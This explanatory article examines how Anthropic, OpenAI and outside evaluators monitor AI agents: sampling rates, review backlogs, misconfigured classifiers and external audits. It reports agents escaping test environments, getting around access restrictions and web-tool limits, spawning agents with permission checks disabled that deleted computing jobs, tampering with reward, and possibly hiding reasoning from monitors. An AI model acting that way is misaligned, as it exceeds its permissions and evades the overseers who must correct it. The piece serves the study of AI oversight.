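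Timing matters as much as coverage in such cases. A monitor that read the PyPI run the next day might have helped Anthropic warn the affected company sooner, but it could not have kept the package off the 15 systems. Even OpenAI's 30-minute target for sending serious cases to human reviewers, measured from publication, could have left the package online for half as long as it actually was.

By the end of August, Anthropic had put a real-time classifier on its internal evaluations. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company built a similar classifier for higher-risk training environments, adjusted to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, and asked outside evaluators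 to monitor their tests continuously.

These changes came after the August risk report's reporting period, which Mowshowitz says ended on 15 July. The rates listed by ai.rud.is may therefore understate how much Anthropic reads now.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, so they don't contradict the result of its September search, but they show that a search for the worst incidents can leave many less serious ones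 undiscovered.

### When reviewers fall behind

Reading more transcripts helps only if somebody can deal with what the monitors find. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026 with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which Claude learns by trial and error. It used automated checks to look for environments that were broken or rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. Anthropic says it was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and that problems began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

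Even a small shortfall in review capacity causes delays that grow each week. If monitors flag 120 environments a week and people can review only 100, the backlog will reach 200 after ten weeks. A more sensitive monitor would make the backlog grow faster unless it also raised fewer false alarms.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and fixed those before reinstating them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

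Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April, said that the checks had found numerous problems but had not caught all of them before training began. The company had not measured how effective the checks were. The number of problems found is a poor substitute for that measurement because it doesn't show how many remained.

To see what such misses could lead to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it had found to reward cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would, so it shows what they can cause but not how much harm a few of them do in a normal training mix.

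Human capacity may limit the monitoring of agents in the same way. Let f be the share of recognised bad transcripts that survive later filtering and reach a person. The chance that nobody sees any of n bad transcripts is then

(1 − qrf)^n.

If the filter wrongly discards half of them, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one reaches a person rises from 14 to 29 at 25 per cent sampling, and from about 1,870 to about 3,740 at 0.2 per cent. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach human review.

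### Faults that a bigger budget would not fix

Some traffic goes unchecked because of a setup mistake, regardless of how much the company planned to spend on checking it. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological content in traffic from Anthropic's data-labelling contractors. According to ai.rud.is, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting disabled the logging of classifier warnings, so reviewers had no drop in recorded warnings to investigate.

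Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the system. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors.

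A better way to catch such a fault would be to send a test message that should trigger the classifier and check whether a warning arrives. This takes almost no compute. Anthropic now recommends something similar for hacking evaluations, where evaluators verify the network settings before each one and have the model try to escape under close supervision.

Configuration errors can also damage the evidence that monitors rely on. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, and traced this to several misconfigurations. Such training may teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought, in which case increasing a monitor's reading budget would be of little use.

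The most serious gaps leave no record. In a case from the August report, described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a transcript.

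By contrast, Anthropic could go back to the evaluation transcripts and the contractors' messages because it had kept them. Storing records lets a company correct a poorly chosen sampling rate later, though it doesn't prevent harm. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but at the time of the report, monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

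### What outsiders can verify

GovAI's researchers knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about this kind of monitoring. Google and Meta took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Taking part lets METR examine a company's practices, but it doesn't provide the public with rates to compare with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

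GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective monitoring is overall at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies have published. Its criticisms imply that a company should test the whole process on realistic examples of misbehaviour, including subtle ones, and report how many reach a human reviewer. A coverage figure would also be more informative with the monitor's recognition rate for the same traffic, the typical delay before review and a description of what the figure excludes.

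The office of US Representative Casar asked for similar details in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. It complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of evaluation its 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The January break-in was in addition to those three.

METR has examined some of the evidence that Anthropic has not made public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They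 were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. A separate METR investigation of the break-ins has much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

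In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to employees'. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The staffing objection applies regardless of METR's independence, because a small team will also have to choose which records to read.

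Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Any improvement in oversight will depend on how the company uses the extra time.
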